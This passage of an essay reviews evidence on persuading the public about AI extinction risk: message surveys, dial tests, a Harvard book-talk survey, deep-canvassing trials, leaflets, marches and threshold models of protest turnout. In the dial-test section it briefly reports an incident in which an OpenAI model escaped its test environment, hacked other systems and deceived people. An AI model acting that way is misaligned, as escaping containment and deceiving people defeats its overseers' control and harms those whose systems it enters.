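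The tasks also differed. Seismic's respondents compared short messages side by side, while the British participants spent time reading about a harm before saying what they would do. Dana, the nurse, might pick a sentence about jobs in the first task because it describes her life. But after reading two paragraphs about a data centre that takes a town's water, she might be more willing to act on that issue because the remedy is obvious. A data centre usually needs planning permission and a water permit, so residents know which officials to lobby. ZNetwork's article reports that Seattle adopted a moratorium after its council received more than 96,000 emails. People who fear extinction or losing their jobs to software have no equivalent local office to lobby.

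Seismic's strategy depends on people who act on an everyday harm later becoming more willing to support limits on superintelligence. Neither survey measured whether this happens.

### Whether extinction stories distract people

Some critics accuse campaigners of drawing attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in three preregistered experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then asked them how worried they were about various dangers.

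People who read headlines warning that AI could cause a catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. They were still much more worried about the immediate harms.

The experiments were large and randomised, so they are strong evidence against distraction in the sense of people caring less about one danger after reading about another. But people can tick "very concerned" for every item on a list, whereas their time and money are limited. To test whether extinction crowds out other harms, researchers could give people ten pounds to divide between a charity that works on biased algorithms and one that works on superintelligence, or let them send only one message to their MP. Participants also saw the headlines only once, so the experiments can't show what happens after a year in which extinction takes up most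 of a newspaper's coverage of AI.

### How far an argument moves people's estimates

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI, measured persuasion more directly in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. It surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds in 2024, 500 of them in the main round. It asked how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity with much less power, showed each person one of 11 arguments, and asked again.

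In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate started at 24% (the median was 11%) and rose by about 1.3 percentage points, so one written argument made little difference to views that were already fairly pessimistic.

One of the 11 arguments was a control. AI Impacts presented it as a reason AI might threaten humanity, but it was only an argument that AI could contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the 11, although it ranked third from the bottom at raising their estimates. This is a serious problem for anyone who chooses messages by asking people which ones they find compelling. Some participants were probably being polite or barely reading, and ratings don't distinguish them from people who changed their minds.

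In AI Impacts' first round, counterarguments appeared below each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. If people who changed their estimate were equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 80 tries. The counterarguments are the most likely cause, because estimates tended to rise in the rounds without them. But AI Impacts didn't randomly assign people to see them, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed.

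That small result matters for campaigns because their opponents reply. Most message tests show people only one side's message. In experiments on issues other than AI, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that people who hear strong messages from both sides often end up close to the position that fits their own values. Campaigners should therefore want to know which message still persuades people after they hear the industry's best reply.

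The answer format also affected the results. People gave lower estimates when AI Impacts offered buttons with ranges such as "under 1%" than when they typed a number or used a slider. People using the slider changed their answers more, both up and down, perhaps because it is hard to land on the same number twice. Some of the 35% who changed their answer may have meant to repeat it.

### Asking people whether they have changed their minds

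Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a far bigger effect from a similar exercise. In a survey that took about three minutes, 100 people each read one of four short texts about AI risk. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

He asked people how the text had affected them, whereas AI Impacts asked for an estimate before and after. People find it hard to recall what they thought three minutes ago, and they can easily guess what someone who has just given them an essay about AI risk hopes to hear. His answer scale also biased responses toward greater concern, because it had three options for becoming more concerned and only one for becoming less so. Twenty of the participants were friends and relatives he had recruited to try the survey out, and there was no control group that read an unrelated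 text. The 79% therefore shows little more than that readers were willing to say the text had worked.

A story about people gradually losing control of AI produced the largest average shift of the four texts, 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3. The smallest was 1.24, for an explanation of why an AI might take its goals literally and gather power to achieve them. Wilson acknowledges that with 25 readers per text, differences of this size could easily be chance. Campaigners might still try the story in a larger test, since it gives people something they can picture, which Seismic thinks extinction messages fail to do.

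### Replacing a prediction with an incident

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 gave campaigners an actual event to describe instead of a forecast. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by Engagious, a research firm that tests political messages, compares audiences who heard about the break-in with earlier ones who did not. In a *dial test*, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, which shows researchers which sentences persuade them or put them off. Engagious combined this with focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The two rounds took place on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August.

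The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and deceived people. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. After hearing the account, conservatives as well as liberals found catastrophe plausible.

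Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. The new script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users of AI didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The new claim did better, especially with liberals. Removing a weak argument may also make people trust the rest of the script more.

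These were also focus groups, where participants hear one another's reactions and a confident person can sway the others. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or name a sponsor. It presents the result as a winning case for safety rules, but the optimistic script it tested against that case was weaker than one a competent opponent would have written. Participants didn't believe the script's promises of miraculous progress in health, food and the economy.

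Engagious had expected that starting with familiar harms would earn enough trust to make catastrophe believable. This was not enough in the July groups, but it worked in August, when a real example was added. Seismic's plan also starts with familiar harms, and the July groups suggest that these alone may not convince people that extinction is a risk.

The July participants supported all six policies they heard about, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports, an emergency "kill switch" and stricter controls on exporting chips. Conservatives liked specific measures more than the general idea of "more regulation", because they distrust bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently or that companies would follow them. Some conservative men asked what would stop China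 if America restrained itself, and most of those men backed a binding international agreement.

### Who gives the warning

Citing company chiefs failed to persuade conservatives in the July groups, and the argument from expert opinion did worst of all in AI Impacts' survey. The survey result may not mean that citing authorities is a mistake. As a commenter pointed out, the argument gave 5% as an example of how likely experts think extinction is, but readers' average estimate beforehand was 24%. Many readers would therefore have learned from it that experts were less worried than they were.

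Changing the number might fix that. Telling readers, accurately, that many AI researchers put the chance at 10% or more would give them much less reason to lower their estimates. Wilson's text on expert views ranked second of the four he tested, but his groups were too small to establish the order.

Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, and his colleagues found in a preregistered online experiment that people responded to messages about AI and energy in much the same way whether the named source was a scientist or a journalist. The researchers say this agrees with earlier evidence. Negative messages raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidising AI technology.

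A scientist and a journalist may be too similar for a comparison to reveal much, since neither owns an AI company or belongs to the reader's church. Conservatives might have rejected Altman's warning because he sells AI, because they associate Silicon Valley with liberals, or because a warning from anyone is less persuasive than an event. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to hear the same warning from a company chief, an employee who resigned in protest, a retired general or a local nurse. The results would be useful to campaigners, who put a great deal of effort into collecting famous signatures.

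### Why people reject the comparison with nuclear war

Many people who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement objected to its comparison of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities first found in a survey that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample for their reasons. In that sample, 31.2% disagreed, which the published percentages imply was about 340 people.

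| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

Young people were more likely than older ones to say that other problems came first (43.3% against 27.8%), and many of those who gave this reason mentioned climate change. One person wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Someone who says this might still support strict rules for AI, but the comparison makes it easy for them to disagree. A campaigner could avoid this by describing the danger without ranking it.

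Only 2.9% of people dismissed the danger as science fiction, a response that campaigners worry about a great deal. The true share is probably higher, because some who said only that AI won't cause extinction may have had films in mind. Even so, campaigners will probably hear about climate change and nuclear war much more often than about science fiction.

Rethink Priorities collected people's reasons for their views on AI risk, but people often invent their reasons when a pollster asks. Someone who says AI can't be dangerous because people program it might accept that engineers train it instead, then find another reason to think it isn't dangerous. Only a randomised test can show whether correcting such mistakes changes people's views of the risk.

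The answers also date from 2023, when one person doubted the danger because Siri couldn't take dictation properly. In 2026 a campaigner can respond to people who say "not yet" by describing agents that broke into another company's systems, which is probably why the incident worked so well in the August dial tests.

### From answers to action

Seismic's respondents said which messages would make them act, but nobody checked whether they did. People overestimate how much they will do, partly because they can say they would call a member of Congress without spending the time to do it. Signing a petition at the end of a paid survey is real behaviour, but it is very easy, and a researcher has just spent several minutes drawing the person's attention to the subject.

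Changing people's attitudes may not do much to make them act. In two large experiments on subjects other than AI risk, researchers had chatbots try to persuade 14,779 people. The chatbots raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. If the same is true of AI risk, a campaigner who picks the message that most increases worry could end up with one that is mediocre at recruiting people.

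The effect of one message also fades. Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised when television advertisements ran in different parts of Texas before the 2006 governor's election. The advertisements changed people's voting preferences considerably, but most of the effect was gone within a week. A frightening story about AI might stay with people for longer, but in the tests of AI messages, people answered soon after reading or listening, so the results are evidence only of immediate persuasion or intention, not of a lasting change of mind.

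A better test would be affordable for some of these groups. Researchers could randomly assign 4,000 people to read about jobs and children, about extinction, about both, or about gardening. They would then offer everyone the chance to email their representative about a specific limit on the most powerful AI systems, count the emails, and return three months later to ask how AI ranks among their concerns. If about 5% of people sent an email, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 1,000 would be

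1.96 × √( 2 × 0.05 × 0.95/1,000 ) = 1.9 points.

This would be enough to detect whether one message doubled the number of emails. Fewer people would answer the second survey, so the researchers would need to start with more than 4,000 to measure lasting change as precisely.

Seismic ran its survey nine months before the break-in, and Social Change Lab ran its trial four months before it, so participants in both were judging extinction as a prediction. Extinction messages might score better now because of the break-in. But most of the people Engagious spoke to in August hadn't heard of it, so campaigners may have to tell the public about the break-in before they can benefit from it.

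### Which message for which aim

Campaigners who want people to believe that AI could end humanity have to talk about that risk, and the best evidence supports doing so. The headlines that Hoes and Gilardi tested raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about anything else. Describing the Hugging Face break-in seems to make the warning much more believable, particularly to conservatives, but quoting the heads of AI companies may not persuade conservatives at all.

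Advocates can probably win support for testing, incident reports or a kill switch without mentioning extinction. People in the dial tests backed such rules before they believed in the catastrophe. Naming a specific rule should work better than asking for regulation in general, and advocates can then use the same message with both parties.

Messages about the environment, jobs and children are the most likely to get large numbers of people to do something small. A campaign has more reason to start with the environment in Britain and with jobs or children in the United States, but only because those are the subjects each country's survey included. The request also has to match the message. A parent who has just read about chatbots and children may gladly sign a petition for age limits but see no connection to a treaty on superintelligence.

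The rankings are least useful to a group like PauseAI, which needs a small number of committed people. Its surge of volunteers in September 2026 came in the week a researcher said publicly that AI could kill everyone, so at least some people respond to the message that does worst on average. PauseAI could learn more by randomly varying the message on its sign-up page and counting how many people who signed up after seeing each one are still volunteering six months later.

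Campaigners who want a ban on superintelligence have the least evidence to use, because none of these tests measured whether a message increases support for a ban. The August script comes closest to a complete answer for them, because it moved from familiar harms to a real incident, then to future catastrophe and finally to specific rules. Engagious didn't try opening with the incident, so the familiar harms may have been unnecessary. It could test this by leaving them out of the script for half of its next groups.

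## Talking to people in person

People in those message tests could not ask questions or raise objections, whereas a volunteer at the door can respond to both. In randomised trials, conversations of about ten minutes changed attitudes towards transgender people and immigrants for months. Nobody has shown that a written message about AI has such a lasting effect, but nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of canvassing about AI risk either. The closest evidence is a survey of the audience at a book talk.

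### How a conversation could change a mind

Someone who gets a leaflet about superintelligence while leaving for work will probably throw it away. If a volunteer knocks while they are at home, they have to say something, and they may well stay and listen. In one immigration canvass, about 70% of the people who came to the door for the longest version of the conversation finished it.

Attention alone won't persuade Dana if she has an objection. She may assume that people write an AI's behaviour by hand and could simply tell it not to hurt anyone. A leaflet has room to answer only two or three objections, and if hers isn't one of them, she may conclude that the writer never thought of it. A volunteer talking to her can ask what she thinks and correct that particular mistake. This is useful because people object for many different reasons, as Rethink Priorities found.

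Asking for Dana's opinion may also make her trust the volunteer more. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, draw on psychology experiments to explain that people resist persuasion because changing their minds means admitting they were wrong, and because they dislike feeling manipulated. If the volunteer listens without disapproval, Dana has less reason to be defensive. She may also state the case for worrying about AI in her own words, which psychologists call *self-persuasion*.

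Personal stories help for a similar reason. People find it harder to dispute something that happened to the person in front of them than to counter an argument. The volunteer might describe what first made them worry about AI, and Dana might describe a night when scheduling software left her ward short of nurses.

Finally, the volunteer can hand Dana a pen and ask her to sign a letter to her member of Congress. A leaflet can include the same request, but she would have to remember it later, and refusing a person is more awkward than ignoring a leaflet. This awkwardness helps get people to act, but it makes signatures a worse measure of public opinion, since some people will sign just to end the conversation.

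A conversation can also backfire if the volunteer can't answer a good objection, because the listener may leave more confident that there is nothing to worry about.

### The Harvard book event

About 180 people came to a public talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, the book's co-author, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might be safer than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing and so may understand human goals better. The audience had another 13 minutes for questions, so most people there only listened.

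Kestin and Soares gave the audience the same anonymous survey before and after the event, and published the results in a preprint, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if AI companies continued largely unimpeded. 129 people answered beforehand and 113 afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 people.

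Of those 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The 20-point rise in the median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, and those in the middle of the scale were 20 points wide. A few people moving up one range could raise the median by 20 points.

| How much people had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
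|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The talk seems to have affected newcomers most, which is encouraging for campaigners because most of the public are newcomers too. The fall among experts came from two people and could easily be chance. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone impressed by an hour of new arguments may have decided that they had known little beforehand, which would produce part of the same pattern.

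Twenty-three more people raised their estimate than lowered it, which is 26% of the people matched. If everyone else in the room kept the same estimate, the net figure is 23 out of 180, or 13%. It could be even lower, since forty people answered only the first survey and some of them may have left early because they were unconvinced.

Chance is unlikely to explain the overall result, since it would produce a split as uneven as 29 to 6 only about once in 8,500 tries. Outside news is also an unlikely explanation, because the two surveys were only about an hour apart. But there was no control group to show how much answers change when people are simply asked twice. The audience had also just heard a man argue for a high estimate, and anonymity only partly removes the pressure to agree with him.

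The attendees were also unusually worried about AI before the talk. Their average estimate was about twice the 24% that AI Impacts found among Americans in 2024. AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023 gave an average of 16% and a median of 5%. Before the talk, 93% of the matched attendees already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, so there were few sceptics to persuade.

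Kestin and Soares didn't survey the audience again later, so the result is evidence only of immediate persuasion. They were also the two people on stage, and Soares has an interest in showing that his argument works. They acknowledge most of the study's other weaknesses.

The average rose by more than the 1.3 points that AI Impacts' written arguments produced, but the talk lasted an hour and its audience had chosen to come. A fair comparison would randomly assign people to spend an hour attending the talk, watching a recording of it or reading the argument.

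### Interviews with AI researchers

There is some evidence that one-to-one conversations about AI risk have longer-lasting effects, though it doesn't come from the general public. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 people about the basic arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. Nearly all of them were researchers who had submitted papers to leading AI conferences. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Nearly everyone Gates contacted replied, so the figures don't come only from enthusiasts.

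If the 15% are right about the cause, about one interview in seven produced a conversion. But people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and there was no comparison group of similar researchers who hadn't been interviewed. Text can produce equally impressive reports. After reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, 52% of people in Wilson's pilot said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophe. His readers answered immediately, while Gates waited months, but neither figure shows that talking works better than reading. Unlike Dana, AI researchers can also act on what they hear by changing what they work on.

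### Deep canvassing

*Deep canvassing* is a long, non-judgemental doorstep or telephone conversation in which both people share personal experience. According to Scientific American, the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed it after California voters approved Proposition 8, a ban on same-sex marriage. In 2014 a paper in Science by Michael LaCour and Donald Green seemed to show that one short conversation could lastingly change people's views on same-sex marriage.

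Two other political scientists, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, found irregularities in that paper's data while working on a follow-up, according to *LA LGBT Center's canvassing conversations reduce transphobia, study finds* (2016). Science retracted the paper in 2015. LaCour, its first author, had admitted to falsifying some details of the study, including some about data collection, according to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016), so the paper is not evidence for deep canvassing. Broockman and Kalla's own trial, *Durably reducing transphobia*, is much better evidence, partly because they designed it to rule out the usual objections.

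Broockman and Kalla began by inviting 68,378 registered voters in the Miami area to take an online survey about many subjects, and 1,825 did. They then randomly assigned half of these people's households to a conversation with a canvasser about transgender people, and the other half to one about recycling. Of those who took the survey, 501 came to the door. People who answer the door may differ from people who don't, so sending canvassers to both groups let the researchers compare only people who had answered.

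The conversations about transgender people averaged about ten minutes. Canvassers first asked voters for their views on a law protecting transgender people from discrimination and showed them a video with arguments from both sides. They then asked each voter to describe a time when someone had judged them for being different, and to consider how that experience might resemble a transgender person's. At the end, they asked whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind.

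Broockman and Kalla measured the results in further rounds of the online survey three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later. Each round contained dozens of unrelated questions, and nobody showed any sign of connecting the survey with the canvassers. This protected against demand effects far better than the anonymous poll at Harvard did. People who had talked about transgender people felt about 10 points warmer towards them on a "feeling thermometer" than people who had talked about recycling. The difference was still there after three months, among both Democrats and Republicans. By comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012.

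The evidence that the conversations changed views on the law is weaker. The two groups supported it equally in the first two surveys. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know what "transgender" meant, so they recorded a new plan and added a definition to the question. In the six-week survey, people who had talked about transgender people supported the law 0.36 points more on a scale from −3 to +3. The gap was about the same immediately after everyone watched an advertisement attacking such laws. This result is useful to AI campaigners, whose opponents also advertise, but the estimates are imprecise.

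### Stories and arguments

The Miami trial couldn't show which part of the conversation worked. In 2018, Kalla and Broockman tested this with canvassers in Tennessee and California who talked to voters about unauthorised immigrants. One group of households had the full conversation, with personal stories and arguments. A second group heard the arguments without the stories, and a third had a short conversation about something else. Canvassers reached 2,374 people across the three groups.

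The full conversation reduced hostility towards immigrants by 0.08 standard deviations, averaged over surveys up to about four and a half months later, which is roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. People who had the full conversation strongly supported 33% of the pro-immigrant policies in the survey, compared with 29% in the group that discussed something else. Conversations that used only arguments had no detectable effect.

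This experiment supports the use of stories, although the conversations with stories were also longer, averaging 11 minutes rather than 5. The effect was about half as large as in Miami, but it still appeared during an election campaign in which Donald Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) later compared different uses of stories and found support for *perspective-getting*, which means hearing about another person's experience.

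Deep canvassing is expensive, so researchers have started testing cheaper versions by telephone and with chatbots. *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a chatbot version.

### Why most election canvassing fails

A ten-minute conversation that changes attitudes for months may be hard to believe, given the evidence on ordinary campaigning. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new studies and concluded that the best estimate of such campaigning's effect on which candidate people choose in a general election is zero. For calls and visits in the last two months before an election, the average effect was 0.58 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

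Kalla and Broockman ran their own studies with Working America, a large canvassing organisation. Its canvassers were very effective in other circumstances, so poor canvassing doesn't explain the weak results. Before Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, they raised support for their candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. In August 2016 they raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio by about 6 points, but the gain had disappeared by election day.

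| Contact | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep canvassing on transgender people, Miami | About 10 points warmer | Still present after 3 months |
| Arguments and stories about immigrants | 0.11 standard deviations more support for inclusive policies | 0.08 after 3 to 6 months |
| Ordinary canvass, Philadelphia primary | 11 points | 9 points in the last week, but very uncertain |
| Ordinary canvass, Ohio Senate race | 6 points | Zero by election day |
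| Calls and visits close to general elections | 0.58 points on average, possibly zero | |

Kalla and Broockman explain this pattern by party labels and timing. Most voters in a general election can choose by party, and by the final weeks they have already heard any arguments they were going to take in. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters have more use for what a canvasser tells them. The same is true of ballot measures, where the combined experiments also found clear effects. Earlier in a general election campaign, a canvasser may be the first to raise a subject, but any effect on voters fades as they hear from the other side.

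Deep canvassing avoids part of the problem because it asks people to reconsider a group or a policy, not to desert their party's candidate. The style of conversation also matters, though apparently not everywhere. In Philadelphia, an ordinary script worked well without people exchanging stories. On immigration, where the parties had taken opposite sides and voters had heard the arguments many times, ordinary arguments failed and stories had a small effect. This suggests that arguments can persuade people who haven't yet taken a side, but that people with firm views need something else. That conclusion rests on only a few experiments, which measured different things.

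Canvassers are more reliable at turning out supporters than at persuading people. Working America raised turnout by nearly 2 points in North Carolina in 2016, and Kalla and Broockman estimate that this gained more votes than trying to persuade people would have.

### Which side AI risk falls on

AI risk resembles the Philadelphia primary more than a general election in two respects. The arguments are still new to many people, since only about half of Americans told Pew in early 2026 that they had heard a lot about AI, and presumably fewer had heard why it might resist being switched off. Party cues are also fairly weak, with Harris and Trump voters equally likely to think that catastrophe is almost certain. Few people have publicly taken a position they would be embarrassed to give up. This suggests that an ordinary conversation, with clear arguments and answers to objections, could persuade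 a fair number of people.

The advantage may not last, because liberals and conservatives are already moving apart on AI. If the parties take opposite sides, voters will be able to take their cue from their party, and canvassers may find it as hard to change minds about AI as about immigration. Even now, the Ohio result suggests that people can agree with a canvasser in August and forget about it by November. Persuading people to vote against their own party because of AI would be even harder.

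AI risk is a less natural subject for deep canvassing because nobody can remember a superintelligence taking control, as voters in Miami could remember being judged unfairly. Perspective-getting needs a person whose experience bears on the issue, and the best available storytellers may be engineers who left AI companies because they were frightened. A volunteer could also talk about how they came to worry. But deep canvassing has mainly changed how people feel about a group, while the claim that AI could cause extinction is a prediction. A voter could sympathise with a frightened volunteer and still think the volunteer was wrong. Broockman and Kalla warned that their Miami result might not extend even to other kinds of prejudice.

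The Seismic Foundation recommends starting with everyday subjects, which suit stories much better than extinction does because many people have some experience of them. But no trial has tested whether concern about these subjects leads to concern about extinction in doorstep conversations.

Researchers could find out by copying the Miami design, with one group hearing arguments about extinction, a second also exchanging stories, and a third talking about recycling. They would need many people, because the effects are likely to be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, each group needs about

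15.7 × (1 − r²)/d²

people, where r is the correlation between their answers before and after. With d = 0.08 and no earlier survey to compare with (r = 0), that is about 2,450 people per group. An earlier survey with r = 0.8 reduces it to about 880, which is one reason Broockman and Kalla survey people before the canvassers visit. Reaching even 880 is hard. In Miami, 68,378 invitations produced 385 people who answered the door and completed the three-month survey, or one for every 178 invitations. At that rate, three groups of 880 would require about 470,000 invitations.

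### Leaflets and street stalls

PauseAI's volunteers hand out leaflets and run stalls, and their anecdotes are the main evidence of how strangers react when approached about AI risk. The volunteers haven't published systematic counts, and those who write advice on approaching strangers enjoyed it enough to continue. One of them, Nathan Metzger, describes himself as an introvert who felt physically ill at the thought of approaching strangers, then started having fun after about an hour.

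According to PauseAI's *Flyering Guide*, more people refuse a leaflet than accept one, but the vast majority of encounters are positive. The guide warns that mentioning extinction at the start can put people off. It suggests saying that PauseAI is trying to close the gap between what experts say about AI and what most people know. If someone is worried about a different danger, it advises volunteers to accept that concern and invite the person to join anyway. This is similar to the non-judgemental listening in deep canvassing, but deep canvassing is meant to change people's minds, while the guide tells volunteers to "aim to inform, not to persuade" because many people are already concerned and don't know what to do about it. PauseAI mostly uses leaflets for mobilisation, for which the evidence from elections is more encouraging than it is for persuasion.

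PauseAI gives bolder advice for stalls than for leaflets, suggesting a sign that reads "AI could lead to human extinction. Change my mind." This doesn't necessarily contradict its advice on leaflets, because passers-by can read a sign and decide whether to stop. Those who stop will be more curious or more argumentative than average, so volunteers shouldn't treat them as representative of the public. PauseAI also encourages volunteers to film these conversations for social media. The videos may reach more people, but being filmed could make the person at the stall less willing to admit a doubt or change their mind.

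A PauseAI organiser who welcomes new members estimates that roughly a quarter to a half of people are open to the idea of existential risk or have already heard of it. Most of the others don't argue, but they pay more attention when the conversation turns to unemployment, military uses or deepfakes. Some people are suspicious at first because they think the volunteer is promoting AI. In the organiser's experience, the strongest resistance comes from people who believe social change is impossible. If that is typical, volunteers may need a good answer to "nothing will stop it" more than another argument that AI is dangerous.

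The organiser suggested that anyone who doubted this could take a clipboard to a busy street and record the reactions. Someone else replied that volunteers should never write while a person is talking, because it changes what people say.

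## Marches, protests and other visible supporters

A volunteer at a stall can talk to one or two people at a time, while a march may pass thousands who never speak to anyone in it. Suppose Dana, the nurse who worries about AI but has never acted on it, was eating lunch in San Francisco on 11 July 2026 when a few hundred people walked past with signs saying "Survival over profits" and "AI is not inevitable". Without hearing an argument, she could see that others shared her worry, that they cared enough to give up a Saturday, and roughly what sort of people they were.

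*Visible supporters* are people whose support others can see and attribute to a real person. They include the marchers and anyone who runs a stall, puts a sign in their window or signs a pledge under their own name.

### What a bystander can tell from a crowd

Marching takes more commitment than telling a pollster that you are very concerned about AI, and a hunger strike takes much more. In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, where Waite (2025) interviewed the protesters for *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*. Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI did the same outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. People who go hungry for a belief are almost certainly sincere, but they may still be wrong, and a passer-by who has never heard their argument may decide that they are fanatics.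 Gadget Review's *Protesters Target Anthropic and Google DeepMind* called the tactic medieval but well suited to TikTok.

Bystanders also look for people like themselves. At the London march in February 2026, Transformer's reporter met a musician, three picture-book authors and illustrators, and a computing graduate who feared extinction. The marchers he asked about that week's biggest AI story, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, hadn't followed it, so the organisers had evidently reached people who don't keep up with the industry. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, a form for a London march planned for 5 December 2026, let people choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. Bystanders from those groups would then be more likely to see marchers like themselves.

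A crowd with mixed messages is harder to interpret. Some signs in San Francisco called AI a weapon of mass destruction, while others read "Stop slop", a complaint about low-quality AI content. Dana could have gone home knowing that people dislike AI but not that some of them fear extinction.

Putting up signs costs less than gathering a crowd, but it seems to have little effect. Donald Green and colleagues randomised where campaigns put up lawn signs in four American elections. They concluded that signs probably win a candidate some votes, but rarely enough to change the result unless the contest is already close.

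### Not knowing that other people agree

*Pluralistic ignorance* is a shared mistake about what other people think. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) asked 6,119 Americans to estimate what percentage of Americans supported various climate policies. Actual support was between 66% and 80%, but the average guesses were between 37% and 43%. Between 80% and 90% of people guessed too low. Sparkman told Princeton University (2022) that this weakens real support, because people tend to conform to what they think others believe. People who think they are in a minority may also decide that all they can do is win over their friends.

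No one appears to have published the same comparison for AI. A pollster could make it by adding a question about what share of the country people think is worried about extinction. About two thirds of Americans give the possibility at least some weight, and Dana might guess far lower if nobody at her hospital ever mentions it. But the gap could be smaller than it is for climate, because newspapers have reported the AI polls widely. Publicising the true level of support helps a campaign only if people had guessed lower, and for some demands they might have guessed higher. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 21% of voters preferred a ban on more powerful systems to mandatory standards, which may surprise a campaigner who assumes that the public wants a ban.

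Turnout is a poor guide to public opinion. About 300 people marched through a city of roughly nine million in February, and anyone judging by that number alone would conclude that hardly anybody cares about AI risk. The effect on a bystander probably depends on what they expected. Three hundred marchers might impress someone who thought the fear existed only online, but disappoint someone who had read that most of the country shares it.

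### The missing second person

Even people who know that others agree with them may wait for someone else to go first. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this with an imaginary crowd of 100 people, each of whom has a *threshold*, the number of others who must join before they will. One person has a threshold of 0 and will start alone, the next has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. Once the first person starts, the person with a threshold of 1 joins. That makes two, so the person with a threshold of 2 joins, and eventually all 100 have joined.

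If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still joins, but nobody is willing to be second, and the crowd stays at one. An observer might think the first group of a hundred was passionate and the second indifferent, although their average thresholds are 49.50 and 49.51.

More generally, let N(r) be the number of people whose threshold is r or lower. When r people have joined, N(r) people are willing to be there, so the crowd grows as long as N(r) > r and stops when

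N(r) = r.

In the first group, N(r) is always one more than r until everyone has joined. In the second, N(0) = 1 and N(1) = 1, so growth stops after the first person joins. If that person had brought a friend from outside the group, both people with a threshold of 2 would have joined them and everyone else would have followed.

Real people don't count so precisely. Friends probably also matter more to them than strangers, as an experiment on Facebook suggests. But the model explains why polls can't predict turnout, and why a few people who don't mind looking foolish can be so useful to a campaign.

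### Marching only if enough others will

A conditional pledge can make up for the missing second person. Suppose an organiser tells Granovetter's second group that a march will take place only if 50 people sign up. Anyone with a threshold of 49 or lower can sign safely, because they will either march with at least 49 others or stay at home. Exactly 50 people have thresholds that low, so the march goes ahead, and the other 50 join one by one as they see it grow.

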